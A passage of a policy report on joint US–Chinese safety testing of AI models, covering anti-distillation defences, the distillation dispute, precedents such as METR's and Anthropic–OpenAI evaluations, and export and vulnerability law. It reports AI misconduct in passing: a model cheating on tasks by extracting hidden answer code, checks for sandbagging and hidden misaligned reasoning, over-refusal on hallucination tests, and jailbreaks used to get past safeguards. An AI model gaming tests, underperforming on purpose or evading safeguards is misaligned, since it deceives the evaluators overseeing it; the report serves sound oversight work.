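Showing only summaries of a model's reasoning also gives less protection than it seems to. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found in *The Distillation Game* that student models learned something useful from the reasoning summaries of leading commercial models. Javaheri and colleagues trained one copy of a small student model on text they reconstructed from summaries and answers, and a second copy on full traces. The second copy did better at first, but after reinforcement learning there was essentially no difference. They got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, although they did not test the companies' strongest models. Summaries have other uses, such as keeping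 memorised passwords out of a model's visible text.

So if a host hides the model's reasoning from visiting testers, they lose much of what they came for, but a determined distiller still gets most of what it needs. Letting testers read reasoning traces without keeping copies is more promising, and belongs with the sealed forms of testing discussed later.

### Limiting the volume

A cap on requests can easily rule out a campaign of millions of exchanges, because no joint test needs that many, but a cap low enough to rule out distillation on the scale of s1 would ruin the test. If the host allowed 1,000 transcripts instead of 4,000, the visitors could attempt each of the 400 tasks only two or three times, and they would have about a 97 per cent chance of missing a fault that occurs in 1 per cent of attempts at a given task.

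A tight cap on transcripts makes the remaining ones less useful to a distiller, who has fewer to choose from. In the s1 experiment, 1,000 random examples added 10 points, while 1,000 carefully filtered ones added 23. But the cap also hurts testers, because rare faults are the ones they are least likely to find without many transcripts.

### Marking the text

A host can also mark its outputs so that the mark is detectable in a student model trained on them. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite reasoning traces without changing the answers. They could detect the mark in students trained on the rewritten text, with essentially no false alarms.

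This suits a joint test better than a public service because few people receive the text, so a mark in a competitor's model would point to a short list of suspects. If the visitors' company publishes its weights or sells access, the host can look for the mark itself. But it would learn of the copying only after the student model existed, and no one can untrain a model that is already on other people's computers. Javaheri and colleagues also warn that subtle patterns in text tend to disappear when somebody rephrases it.

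Rewriting traces may damage the test somewhat. Ma and colleagues report that it preserved or even improved the teacher's performance, but Allouah and colleagues found that it could badly reduce the quality of the traces. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes another rewriting method, which aims to keep traces readable and informative, and notes that traces are full of self-talk that carries little reasoning. A safety tester might still value this self-talk, because it can include asides such as "this looks like an evaluation", and deleting those would remove evidence.

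### Altering the text

The defence that most clearly spoils a safety test is changing the model's output so that students learn less from it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced a well-known version. As the teacher chooses each token, the host uses a small stand-in student to adjust the probabilities, favouring tokens that are still plausible for the teacher but would make poor training data. In the original experiments, this made students perform much worse for the same level of teacher performance.

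Later tests found problems with this method. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that the altered traces are often ungrammatical, contain nonsense tokens or get stuck in loops. When Allouah and colleagues let the student give more weight to the most useful examples, its accuracy was about 50 per cent higher than that of a student that weighted them equally. On one set of mathematics problems, the original method also required about 2.9 times as much compute for generation, compared with 1.6 times for the defence they propose. If the original method lengthened GPT-6.2 Astra's 15-hour hacking runs by the same ratio, each would take nearly two days.

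Javaheri and colleagues tried the method at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. After reinforcement learning, students of the two milder versions performed almost as well as a student of the unaltered teacher. Only the strongest version did lasting harm to its student, but it also left the teacher hardly worth copying. The researchers think even a 10 per cent loss would probably be too much for a company to impose on its customers. Unnatural traces also make a model less useful to legitimate users, and newer work, including *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026), tries to reduce this trade-off.

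In a safety test, a model made to write worse text would fail more tasks, so the testers would underestimate the danger, an error that elicitation is meant to prevent. They also couldn't trust its reasoning, because they wouldn't know whether an odd sentence came from the model or the defence. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards to make its models' outputs less useful for illicit distillation, and a host that left something similar switched on could alter its visitors' transcripts by accident.

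### Watching the requests

Anthropic says that distillers reveal themselves by sending huge numbers of repetitive prompts that target the same narrow ability. A red team testing one dangerous skill does the same. The host's usual detection would probably flag the visiting testers within a day, so the host would have to exempt their accounts before the test began.

The host could then replace the usual detection with a simpler check, comparing visitors' requests with the agreed list of tasks. Javaheri and colleagues think that defences should look at groups of related queries, which is hard on a public service because distillers spread their traffic over many accounts. In a joint test, the host knows which accounts belong to the visitors. Several thousand general mathematics questions in the middle of a hacking test would be easy to spot. The check adds almost no work to the test, but it catches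 only visitors who stray from the plan, not a team that runs the agreed tasks and takes the transcripts home.

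## The dispute over alleged distillation of American models

A Chinese developer can get an American model's outputs without a joint test. American companies say that since at least late 2024, several Chinese developers have used disguised accounts to collect these outputs in bulk and have trained their own models on them. The Chinese government rejects the accusation. An American company would most likely test with the accused developers, so the dispute affects whether either side would agree to a test and on what terms.

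### How the accusation grew

The dispute became public in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a model that seemed to rival the best American ones at a much lower cost. Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told senators he didn't believe DeepSeek's work was "all above board", according to a Reuters report in Asia Financial. OpenAI said more cautiously that groups in China were trying to replicate American models by distillation, and that it was reviewing whether DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models inappropriately. Naveen Rao, a vice-president at the American company Databricks, called learning from rivals "par for the course" and compared it to car makers buying each other's engines to examine them.

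A year later, OpenAI warned American lawmakers that DeepSeek was targeting its models, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026). Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that Google saw a rise in distillation attacks in the last quarter of 2025 but named no company. Advocates tended to drop such distinctions. In April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, testified to a House committee that all the major American AI companies, including Google, had accused Chinese ones. Mahmood also stated as fact that DeepSeek carried out a distillation attack to create its R1 model, a claim OpenAI was still reviewing in January 2025.

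### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic published the most detailed company account on 23 February 2026. It alleged that three Chinese developers had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it allegedly sought | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Synchronized traffic and shared payment methods; request data that led to particular researchers |
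| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which an ordinary busy customer could easily reach, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly bought access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another took its place.

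DeepSeek also allegedly asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out step by step, which would give a distiller a substitute for Claude's hidden reasoning.

Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions and that other companies saw the same behaviour on their own services in some cases. But it published no logs or account records, so outsiders cannot check these claims. It also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the report to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Anthropic could use its records to identify who sent the requests, but not to measure how much the answers improved the accused companies' models. It still claimed that rapid Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models.

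Many readers of the report were unsympathetic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion in September 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries to train its models.

### Washington takes up the complaint

Two months after Anthropic's report, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made the same complaint in a memo. He described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaking, the use of prompts that get past a model's safeguards, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. TechRadar reported that a State Department cable asked American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

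The two governments discussed the alleged distillation in Chengdu in July. US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some of the collection could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against conduct that did amount to theft but made no concrete commitments, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List, a trade blacklist.

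On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named six companies. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The allegations against each company, as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets them out, include these:

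| Company | American models it allegedly used | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and many others | Training Kimi K3 and Kimi K2 |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Customer service and agentic work in its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini models | Training M2 |
| StepFun | Claude models and several versions of GPT-5 | Coding and agentic work in Step 4 |
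| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies described a grey market of "transfer stations", services that resell American models cheaply and hide where requests come from. They alleged that MiniMax had tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

The advisory is specific, but some of its claims are weaker evidence than they seem. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld notes that this was an inference and that they presented no direct evidence of state direction. The agencies also wrote that MiniMax had switched its traffic to a new Claude model within a day. Anthropic had published that claim in February, so the agencies may well be relying on its evidence rather than a second source.

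The dates are a problem for the agencies' claims about DeepSeek. The agencies called the company's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. That figure dates from December 2024, and the first R1 came out in January 2025. Apart from variants of GPT-4, every American model that SecureWorld lists under DeepSeek came out after that, so most of the alleged copying can have helped only later versions of R1 and V3.

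### The Chinese reply

China's Commerce Ministry answered the next day. In the National Law Review translation, it called distillation a neutral method used by companies worldwide, including American ones, and said the accusation had no factual or legal basis. The ministry said American companies extensively distil Chinese models, but only Chinese companies are accused of attacks for it. It objected to security agencies acting on behalf of private businesses, and to user agreements with "broad geographical restrictions and other unfair terms". It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, but offered to discuss AI risks through the dialogue the two presidents had agreed on.

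Much of this is true. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, and the American agencies accept that too. Prominent American developers have also launched products on top of open Chinese models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, July 2026).

American companies can reply that Chinese developers invite others to build on their models by publishing the weights, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to build competing models from their outputs. The Chinese side answers that these terms are unfair. A Chinese developer can't accept Anthropic's conditions and pay the normal price, because Anthropic won't sell to it. But the ministry's statement doesn't mention the fake accounts, and opening thousands of accounts under false names can be wrong even if a company has good grounds to call its rival's terms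 unfair.

The word "attack" has American critics too. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* supports stopping Chinese labs from hacking or jailbreaking American services, but objects to calling this a "distillation attack". The phrase could make people suspicious of a method that universities and small companies depend on.

### What is documented

The best evidence that Chinese researchers train on American outputs comes from their own publications. In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Besides the Shanghai Jiao Tong experiment with o1 answers, it found an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan trained a smaller model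 on plans GPT-4o had written for coordinating programming agents. The documents also describe software that automates distillation and workers who prepare the data. In January, eight government agencies published a manufacturing policy that encourages distillation, but government documents do not tell companies to distil American models.

So the practice is real and fairly open. American companies and agencies claim that the six companies ran secret campaigns, but these documents don't show that. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six responded to requests for comment on the advisory.

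Another kind of evidence comes from the models' own answers. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, cites a study led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who jailbroke Chinese models and asked them who they were. Alibaba's Qwen-Max answered that it was Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. These answers fit the accusation but don't prove it, because users have posted huge numbers of chatbot conversations online, and a model trained on ordinary web pages could pick up the wrong name without distillation.

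### How much it explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chips also matter. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek's V4 was significantly delayed because the company tried and failed to train it on Huawei processors before returning to Nvidia's.

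New defences may soon test these claims. On 12 October, Anthropic said preliminary evidence showed that its new measures had cut the data unauthorized distillers could extract by about 90 to 99 per cent. On 20 November, OpenAI reported that, in internal tests, attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning from its earlier requests succeeded 54 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent with the better protected GPT-6.2 Astra. Both sets of figures come from unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾* (2026), which notes that they are the companies' own tests and estimates.

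If distillation is the main source of Chinese progress, Chinese models should now fall further behind. Some people in China expect this. A researcher at a large Chinese company told the technology outlet 36Kr that getting useful data might now take ten attempts instead of one. Someone in the AI data business told 36Kr that the new defences could hurt more than chip restrictions. Both sources were anonymous, and the article is no longer online.

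Even a wider gap would be hard to interpret, because Washington tightened chip rules in the same months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* estimates that the distillation defences and the loss of rented chips in other Asian countries could together widen the gap from between three and six months to about nine. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a Chinese developer that could no longer distil American models but kept its rented chips, or the reverse.

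### Why the law is unsettled

Distillation itself is not illegal. The American complaint is about how the developers got the outputs. Several areas of law might apply, though none fits the case well.

Contract law offers the most obvious remedy. A company can close the account of a customer who breaks its terms on competing models, or sue. But to recover damages, it has to prove who was behind an account opened under a false name through a reseller, and then collect from a company in another country. When Anthropic published its report, it had not announced a lawsuit against the three developers.

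Copyright is less helpful. American law protects only works with a human author, so text that a model wrote by itself probably has no copyright to infringe. OpenAI's terms also assign any rights in an answer to the customer who asked for it.

Trade secret law fits some of the allegations better. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, the main federal statute, treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret but allows reverse engineering. Answers that anyone can buy are hardly secret, but a hidden reasoning trace might be, and using a false account looks like misrepresentation. The American case is therefore strongest against jailbreaks and disguised accounts, and weakest against training on ordinary answers.

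Neither government has drawn a clear line between ordinary use of foreign models and theft. American officials in Chengdu said that "some" of the activity "could" be theft. Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use ends and organized collection begins, according to a Reuters source. Washington has threatened sanctions, which it can impose without settling the question because blacklisting a company doesn't require proving theft in court. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, but as of June 2026 the administration had held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

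A joint test could avoid much of this uncertainty. The visiting company would sign a contract in its own name, and the contract could ban training on the transcripts and send disputes to an arbitrator in a third country. American and Chinese courts both enforce foreign arbitration awards under the New York Convention. The host would still have to prove a breach, for example by finding its mark in the visitor's next model.

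### What it means for a joint test

The six companies in the advisory include the makers of some of the strongest Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the Chinese entries on one widely used index in late November. An American host could avoid political trouble by inviting ByteDance, Baidu or Tencent, which the agencies did not name, but the two countries' leading developers would still not be testing each other's models.

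The MiniMax allegation is the best available clue to how valuable early access is. Anthropic says that when it released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If so, MiniMax valued the new model's outputs well above the older model's. The clue is limited, since switching models can take only a one-line code change, and slightly more than half the traffic stayed where it was. Still, a visiting team would have an unreleased model to itself, perhaps for weeks and possibly without its safeguards, whereas every distiller could reach Anthropic's new model on the same day.

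However, the invented test's 200,000 exchanges are about 1.5 per cent of what MiniMax allegedly collected, and a company that could buy millions of exchanges from a reseller would gain little from so few. But if the new defences work as well as Anthropic says, a campaign on MiniMax's scale would now bring in between 130,000 and 1.3 million exchanges. The harder it becomes to collect exchanges through public access, the more valuable the transcripts from a joint test become to a distiller, and the more carefully the host has to guard them.

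Supporters of testing can also argue that the alleged campaigns depended on disguise. In a joint test, the host knows who holds each account, caps the requests and logs them all, so it doesn't need the kind of inference that makes Anthropic's attributions hard to check. Visitors who misused their access would also risk their company's reputation and its next invitation. Sceptics can answer that companies willing to open thousands of false accounts won't keep a promise about transcripts.

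The sceptics' point seems right about transcripts but much weaker about testing as a whole. If the host is worried that transcripts could be used as training data, it can stop the visitors from taking them away. The allegations give no reason to think that a score or a short description of a fault would help anyone distil a model.

The advisory creates another problem for testers. The agencies recommend that American companies give worse answers, for instance with shallower reasoning, to accounts they suspect of distillation, without telling the account holders. They also say that companies should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any such changes. A red team from Alibaba or Moonshot would be both a suspect and an outside evaluator. If the host followed the advice for suspects, the team would unknowingly test a weakened model. The host would have to promise unaltered answers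 in writing, and the team would need a way to check this, such as comparing a sample of its results with those of an evaluator both sides trust.

The accused companies also have reasons to be wary. American visitors to a Chinese developer could ask its unreleased model who made it, look for factual mistakes it shares with Claude, or search its outputs for an American company's watermark. Their findings could reach officials who are threatening sanctions. And if a Chinese company sent testers to the United States and its next model was much better, American critics might attribute the improvement to the test, whatever the real cause. In that case, a complete log of requests would protect the visitors as much as the host.

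Stronger defences against distillation may not make Washington more willing to cooperate. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes people in Washington who want tighter export controls and anti-distillation measures so that the United States can get far enough ahead to slow down safely. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

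## What existing safety tests let testers see and keep

The closest precedent for rivals testing each other's models involved two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. In June and early July 2025, each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models, and they published their findings on 27 August.

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, but only those already on sale. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used the other's ordinary developer API, and each relaxed some of the safety filters outside its own models for the tests. OpenAI did not offer GPT-5, which it released in August 2025.

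Anthropic mainly used an agent built on Claude. The agent held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns with the models under test. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with plainly harmful requests, such as recipes for drugs and bombs. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in its hallucination tests and resisted some jailbreaks less well than o3 did.

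Neither company learned much that it couldn't have bought. Anthropic left out every test that depends on a model's private reasoning. The exercise exposed more of the companies' testing know-how. OpenAI's red-teamers had written long sequences of prompts to break OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI replayed them on Claude, so they passed through Anthropic's servers. The safety value was mostly in confirming known concerns. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, although it valued the unfamiliar scenarios.

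On 1 August, between the joint tests and the reports on them, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. According to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), OpenAI's engineers had been using the programming tool Claude Code ahead of GPT-5's launch, which Anthropic considered a breach of its terms. OpenAI replied that it was doing standard benchmarking and safety work. Techzine (2025) reports that both companies said the cut-off was unrelated to the joint tests. Anthropic told WIRED that it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

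The dispute was partly about what a test is for. OpenAI had reportedly compared Claude with its own models on coding and creative writing as well as on self-harm and defamation, according to The Decoder. Comparing models on self-harm is safety work, while comparing them on coding helps a competitor decide what to fix before a launch. If two companies in the same city, under the same law, couldn't agree on where safety testing ends and competitive testing begins, an American and a Chinese company would need to put that boundary in writing.

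### The contract behind an outside test

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Under these terms, the outputs of an unreleased model are confidential, and so is anything the testers create or discover by using it. Testers may use this material only for the work OpenAI hired them to do. They may publish for research or education, but OpenAI must first approve the text in writing.

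These terms already forbid a visiting company from training a model on its transcripts. But OpenAI wrote them for organizations such as METR, which don't build rival models, and several clauses would work differently for a competitor.

In one excerpt, the duty of confidence ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. Two years is a long time to protect a score, since the model will probably be obsolete by then, but a good set of training examples may stay useful for longer.

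Under the same excerpt, a company may use anything its staff develop independently, provided those staff had no access to the confidential information. A visiting company would therefore want to keep its testers away from its model builders, so it could later show that a similar idea was its own. The host would want this separation too, but it would be awkward for the visitors, since people who test a company's models well often help to improve them.

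The excerpt also lets testers disclose what a law or court order requires, as long as they try to limit the disclosure and give OpenAI a chance to take part in the proceedings. This is routine for an American tester, but a Chinese tester could have to report to a ministry within two days, with no proceedings for OpenAI to join.

### Assurances instead of training details

When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it had to guard against the possibility that OpenAI was hiding what the model could do. METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of assumptions on which METR's conclusions depended, and OpenAI answered it. OpenAI could have settled the matter by opening its training records instead.

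OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 summarizes some of the answers. The last column below is an estimate of what they would tell a competitor.

| What OpenAI told METR | Why METR needed it | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Otherwise innocent-looking traces would prove little | One choice in the training recipe |
| The abilities METR measured fit the trend in effective training compute | A surprise could mean that METR had missed something | The model involved no sudden leap |
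| Staff knew of no elicitation technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance | Otherwise METR's score would be too low | OpenAI had no large hidden advantage in elicitation |

The answers take up a few lines and contain no code, data or design. METR also spent three weeks with GPT-5, and a monitoring program based on o4-mini searched 789 runs for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose but found no clear evidence of it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the checklist increased METR's confidence that the results were not misleading.

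A checklist's reliability depends on the honesty of whoever fills it in. METR had worked with OpenAI since 2023, and an American company that lied to it would risk its reputation at home. A Chinese team would have less reason to believe the same answers, and an American team would probably distrust a Chinese host's. The answers can still be useful, because a specific false statement in writing is easier to expose later than an omission. For example, if the host said it had no better scaffold and then launched a product with one, the visitors would see the discrepancy.

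Assurances also come too late for some dangers. METR pointed out that if it had found serious risks, the best time to act would already have passed, because the company was using the model internally and thieves could have stolen the weights before METR started testing.

### More access, and who approves the report

By 2026, testers were seeing a good deal more. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning traces, a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex scaffold and new answers to a questionnaire. It needed the detail. The model cheated so often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, that its time horizon depended on how METR treated the cheating:

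| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. A tester who received only pass marks would have reported the highest figure, more than 20 times the lowest, without knowing anything was wrong.

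OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for secrets, and METR changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the test as formal oversight.

A pilot earlier that year had given companies less control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its secrets could be made public. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), no company had the right to approve the public report, but each saw a draft a week before publication.

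The companies were also protected because any of them could withdraw before approving the use of its information, without the public ever knowing that it had taken part. METR also admits that it sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A rule against comparisons might appeal to rivals from two countries, since newspapers would otherwise use the report to rank them.

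METR has publicly criticized a host that gave it access to confidential information. In reviews of Anthropic's own risk assessments, METR received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees, according to its first such review. For another review, Anthropic shared an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, according to METR (2026). In May, METR (2026) published its judgement that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

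| Test | What the testers could reach | Who controlled publication | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | Each other's released models, with some filters relaxed | Each company, after exchanging results | Two detailed reports |
| METR on GPT-5, 2025 | Early access, some reasoning traces, checklist answers | OpenAI reviewed the report | METR's report and OpenAI's summary |
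| METR's pilot, early 2026 | Four companies' best internal models, raw reasoning, internal information | METR, but companies could redact their own secrets or leave | One report on all four companies |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | A version without the usual guard rails, raw reasoning, setup guide | OpenAI had to approve | A short report with its caveats |

Government institutes have similar access but a different relationship with the host. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results. AISI has since tested models with their cyber safeguards off, as it did for Zero Energy. In these tests, a government has the findings as soon as the testers do. The hosts accept this because the governments are their own or an ally's.

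### Records on the testers' servers

Even under a strict contract, testers' computers hold the host's secrets during the work. METR (2026) sorts its data into four classes. The third includes outputs from private models, hidden reasoning and credentials for accessing models without safeguards. The most sensitive class contains information about architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents, so a trusted tester evidently holds the information a competitor would most want.

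METR had two security incidents in the spring of 2026. In March, somebody found a web application that a researcher had left open to the internet, stole a key to a developer's public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May, attackers probed METR's systems, possibly seeking access to frontier models. At about the same time, a fault in METR's public transcript viewer exposed a database that accidentally included some outputs from sensitive models. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the fault. An outside researcher reported the fault, and METR paid a bounty.

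A visiting team would be an even more attractive target for hackers, since its laptops might hold transcripts from a model that nobody else can use. A theft would also be hard to tell apart from a deliberate leak. If outputs from an American model turned up in a Chinese product, the visitors could say that a hacker had taken them, and that might be true.

OpenAI offers testers "zero data retention" where they need it, which means it doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. This protects the testers' methods and any dangerous expert material in their tasks. In a joint test, a full log of requests would protect both sides, but it is hard to combine with zero data retention. The two companies would have to choose between them or leave the log with somebody they both trust.

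### Chinese models that need no invitation

These arrangements all govern access to closed models, but American evaluators have tested many Chinese models without any arrangement because the developers published the weights. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It later tested Moonshot's Kimi models, including Kimi K3 in a July 2026 assessment with AISI. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks its reports on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and a group of DeepSeek and Qwen models "No company involvement", and marks all its reports on American models as partnerships.

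With the weights, CAISI or METR can run any test they like, and no contract limits what they publish. But they have to wait for the release, and they lack information only the developer has: how it trained the model, which scaffold gets the best results and what its own tests found. They also can't see how the company's online service filters dangerous requests, since that software doesn't come with the weights.

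Chinese developers also vary in how open they are. Among four leading developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek published the weights of flagship models in 2026, Kimi K3 and V4 Pro respectively. Alibaba has published many Qwen models but has sold its top Qwen-Max models only as a service, and ByteDance has sold its main Doubao models the same way. A company that publishes one model's weights can also change its policy with the next model.

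Reciprocal access would therefore be worth different amounts to each side:

| Host | What it already gives the other side | What a joint test would add |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer that publishes weights | Everything in the model, after release | A few weeks' notice, assurances about training, the host's own scaffold |
| Chinese developer that keeps its best model closed | Paid access, where foreigners can get it | A version without safeguards, full reasoning, early access |
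| American developer with a closed model | Paid access, which some companies refuse to Chinese customers | A version without safeguards, full reasoning, early access, and lawful access of any kind |

If an American company and Moonshot gave each other the same level of early access, the American company would give up far more than it received. Moonshot could answer that it had already contributed its share by publishing its weights, which anyone in the United States may use for free. Both points are fair, so a sensible trade would be unequal in form, with the American company offering less than full access and Moonshot offering what its weights leave out.

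The assurances would probably be the most valuable part of that for American testers. If Moonshot said whether it had trained a model to hide its reasoning, Americans could interpret the traces they already have. Moonshot would be less willing to explain where its training data came from, given the distillation allegations.

Ordinary reciprocity makes more sense when one host is American and the other is a Chinese host that keeps its models closed. This pairing has the most to gain from a joint test because outsiders know the least about both models.

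### American export rules

A contract between the companies can't override either country's law. The Export Administration Regulations govern American exports of civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology, where "technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use something. Releasing technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Letting the person inspect a document or having a conversation with them can count as a release.

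For a Chinese visitor to an American host, this covers the briefing, the setup guide and the answers to questions, as well as the files. Whether the host needs a licence depends on the kind of technology, who receives it and what they will use it for. Much ordinary software know-how can go to most Chinese companies without one. But Washington added Zhipu, now known as Z.AI, to the Entity List in January 2025, so an American host would need a licence to give Zhipu's testers even ordinary technology that the regulations cover.

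The export control regulations don't apply to published information, which anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. A public report can therefore cross the border freely, as can the scaffolds on AISI's website, but a finding that appears only in a confidential appendix doesn't have this protection. A separate exemption for fundamental research covers results that researchers intend to share widely and are free to publish. A test under terms like OpenAI's, which require host approval and confidential outputs, would have trouble claiming it. Keeping a finding secret to protect the host commercially therefore brings it under export control.

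Transcripts pose an unusual problem for export control because exporters normally classify technology before they release it, but nobody knows what a model will write until the test has run. If a version without safeguards explained how to produce a listed pathogen, the host might have exported controlled biological technology to whoever read the answer. The host could argue that the text only repeated published facts, but a specialist would have to check that claim.

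Hacking tests may also involve technology for developing "intrusion software", which the regulations control. The regulations make an exception for disclosing a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it, so an American tester could tell a Chinese company about a hole in its server software. It is less clear that a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, since the fault is in the model's training and there may be no patch.

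US policy on models themselves has also changed. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The later bar on foreign nationals' use of Fable 5 suggests that the government now sometimes treats access alone as an export. If so, a host could need permission before its visitors entered any prompts.

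In *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), written before most of these events, RAND thought it safer to work with China on risk management procedures and incident reporting than on technical matters, because testing an ability overlaps with training it. It conceded that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same things eventually, but argued that even a few months' lead could matter.

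### Chinese rules on vulnerabilities and exports

China's rules on security vulnerabilities in network products took effect on 1 September 2021. A company that learns of a vulnerability in its own product must report it to the industry ministry's platform within 48 hours. The platform passes reports to the national computer emergency team and to an information centre under the police ministry. The rules encourage, but don't require, people who find vulnerabilities in other companies' products to report them.

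Ignoring that encouragement can have consequences. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that runs on servers all over the world, and told the foundation that maintains it. Although Alibaba Cloud didn't make Log4j, the industry ministry then suspended a cooperation arrangement with the company for six months because it had not reported the flaw to the ministry promptly.

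The rules cover hardware and software but don't mention AI models. A model on sale in an app is software in the everyday sense. A jailbreak may or may not count as a "security vulnerability", because it makes the model misbehave without giving anyone access to a computer. Whether it counts would greatly affect a joint test, as three cases show.

| What Chinese visitors find | If the rules cover AI models |
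|---|---|
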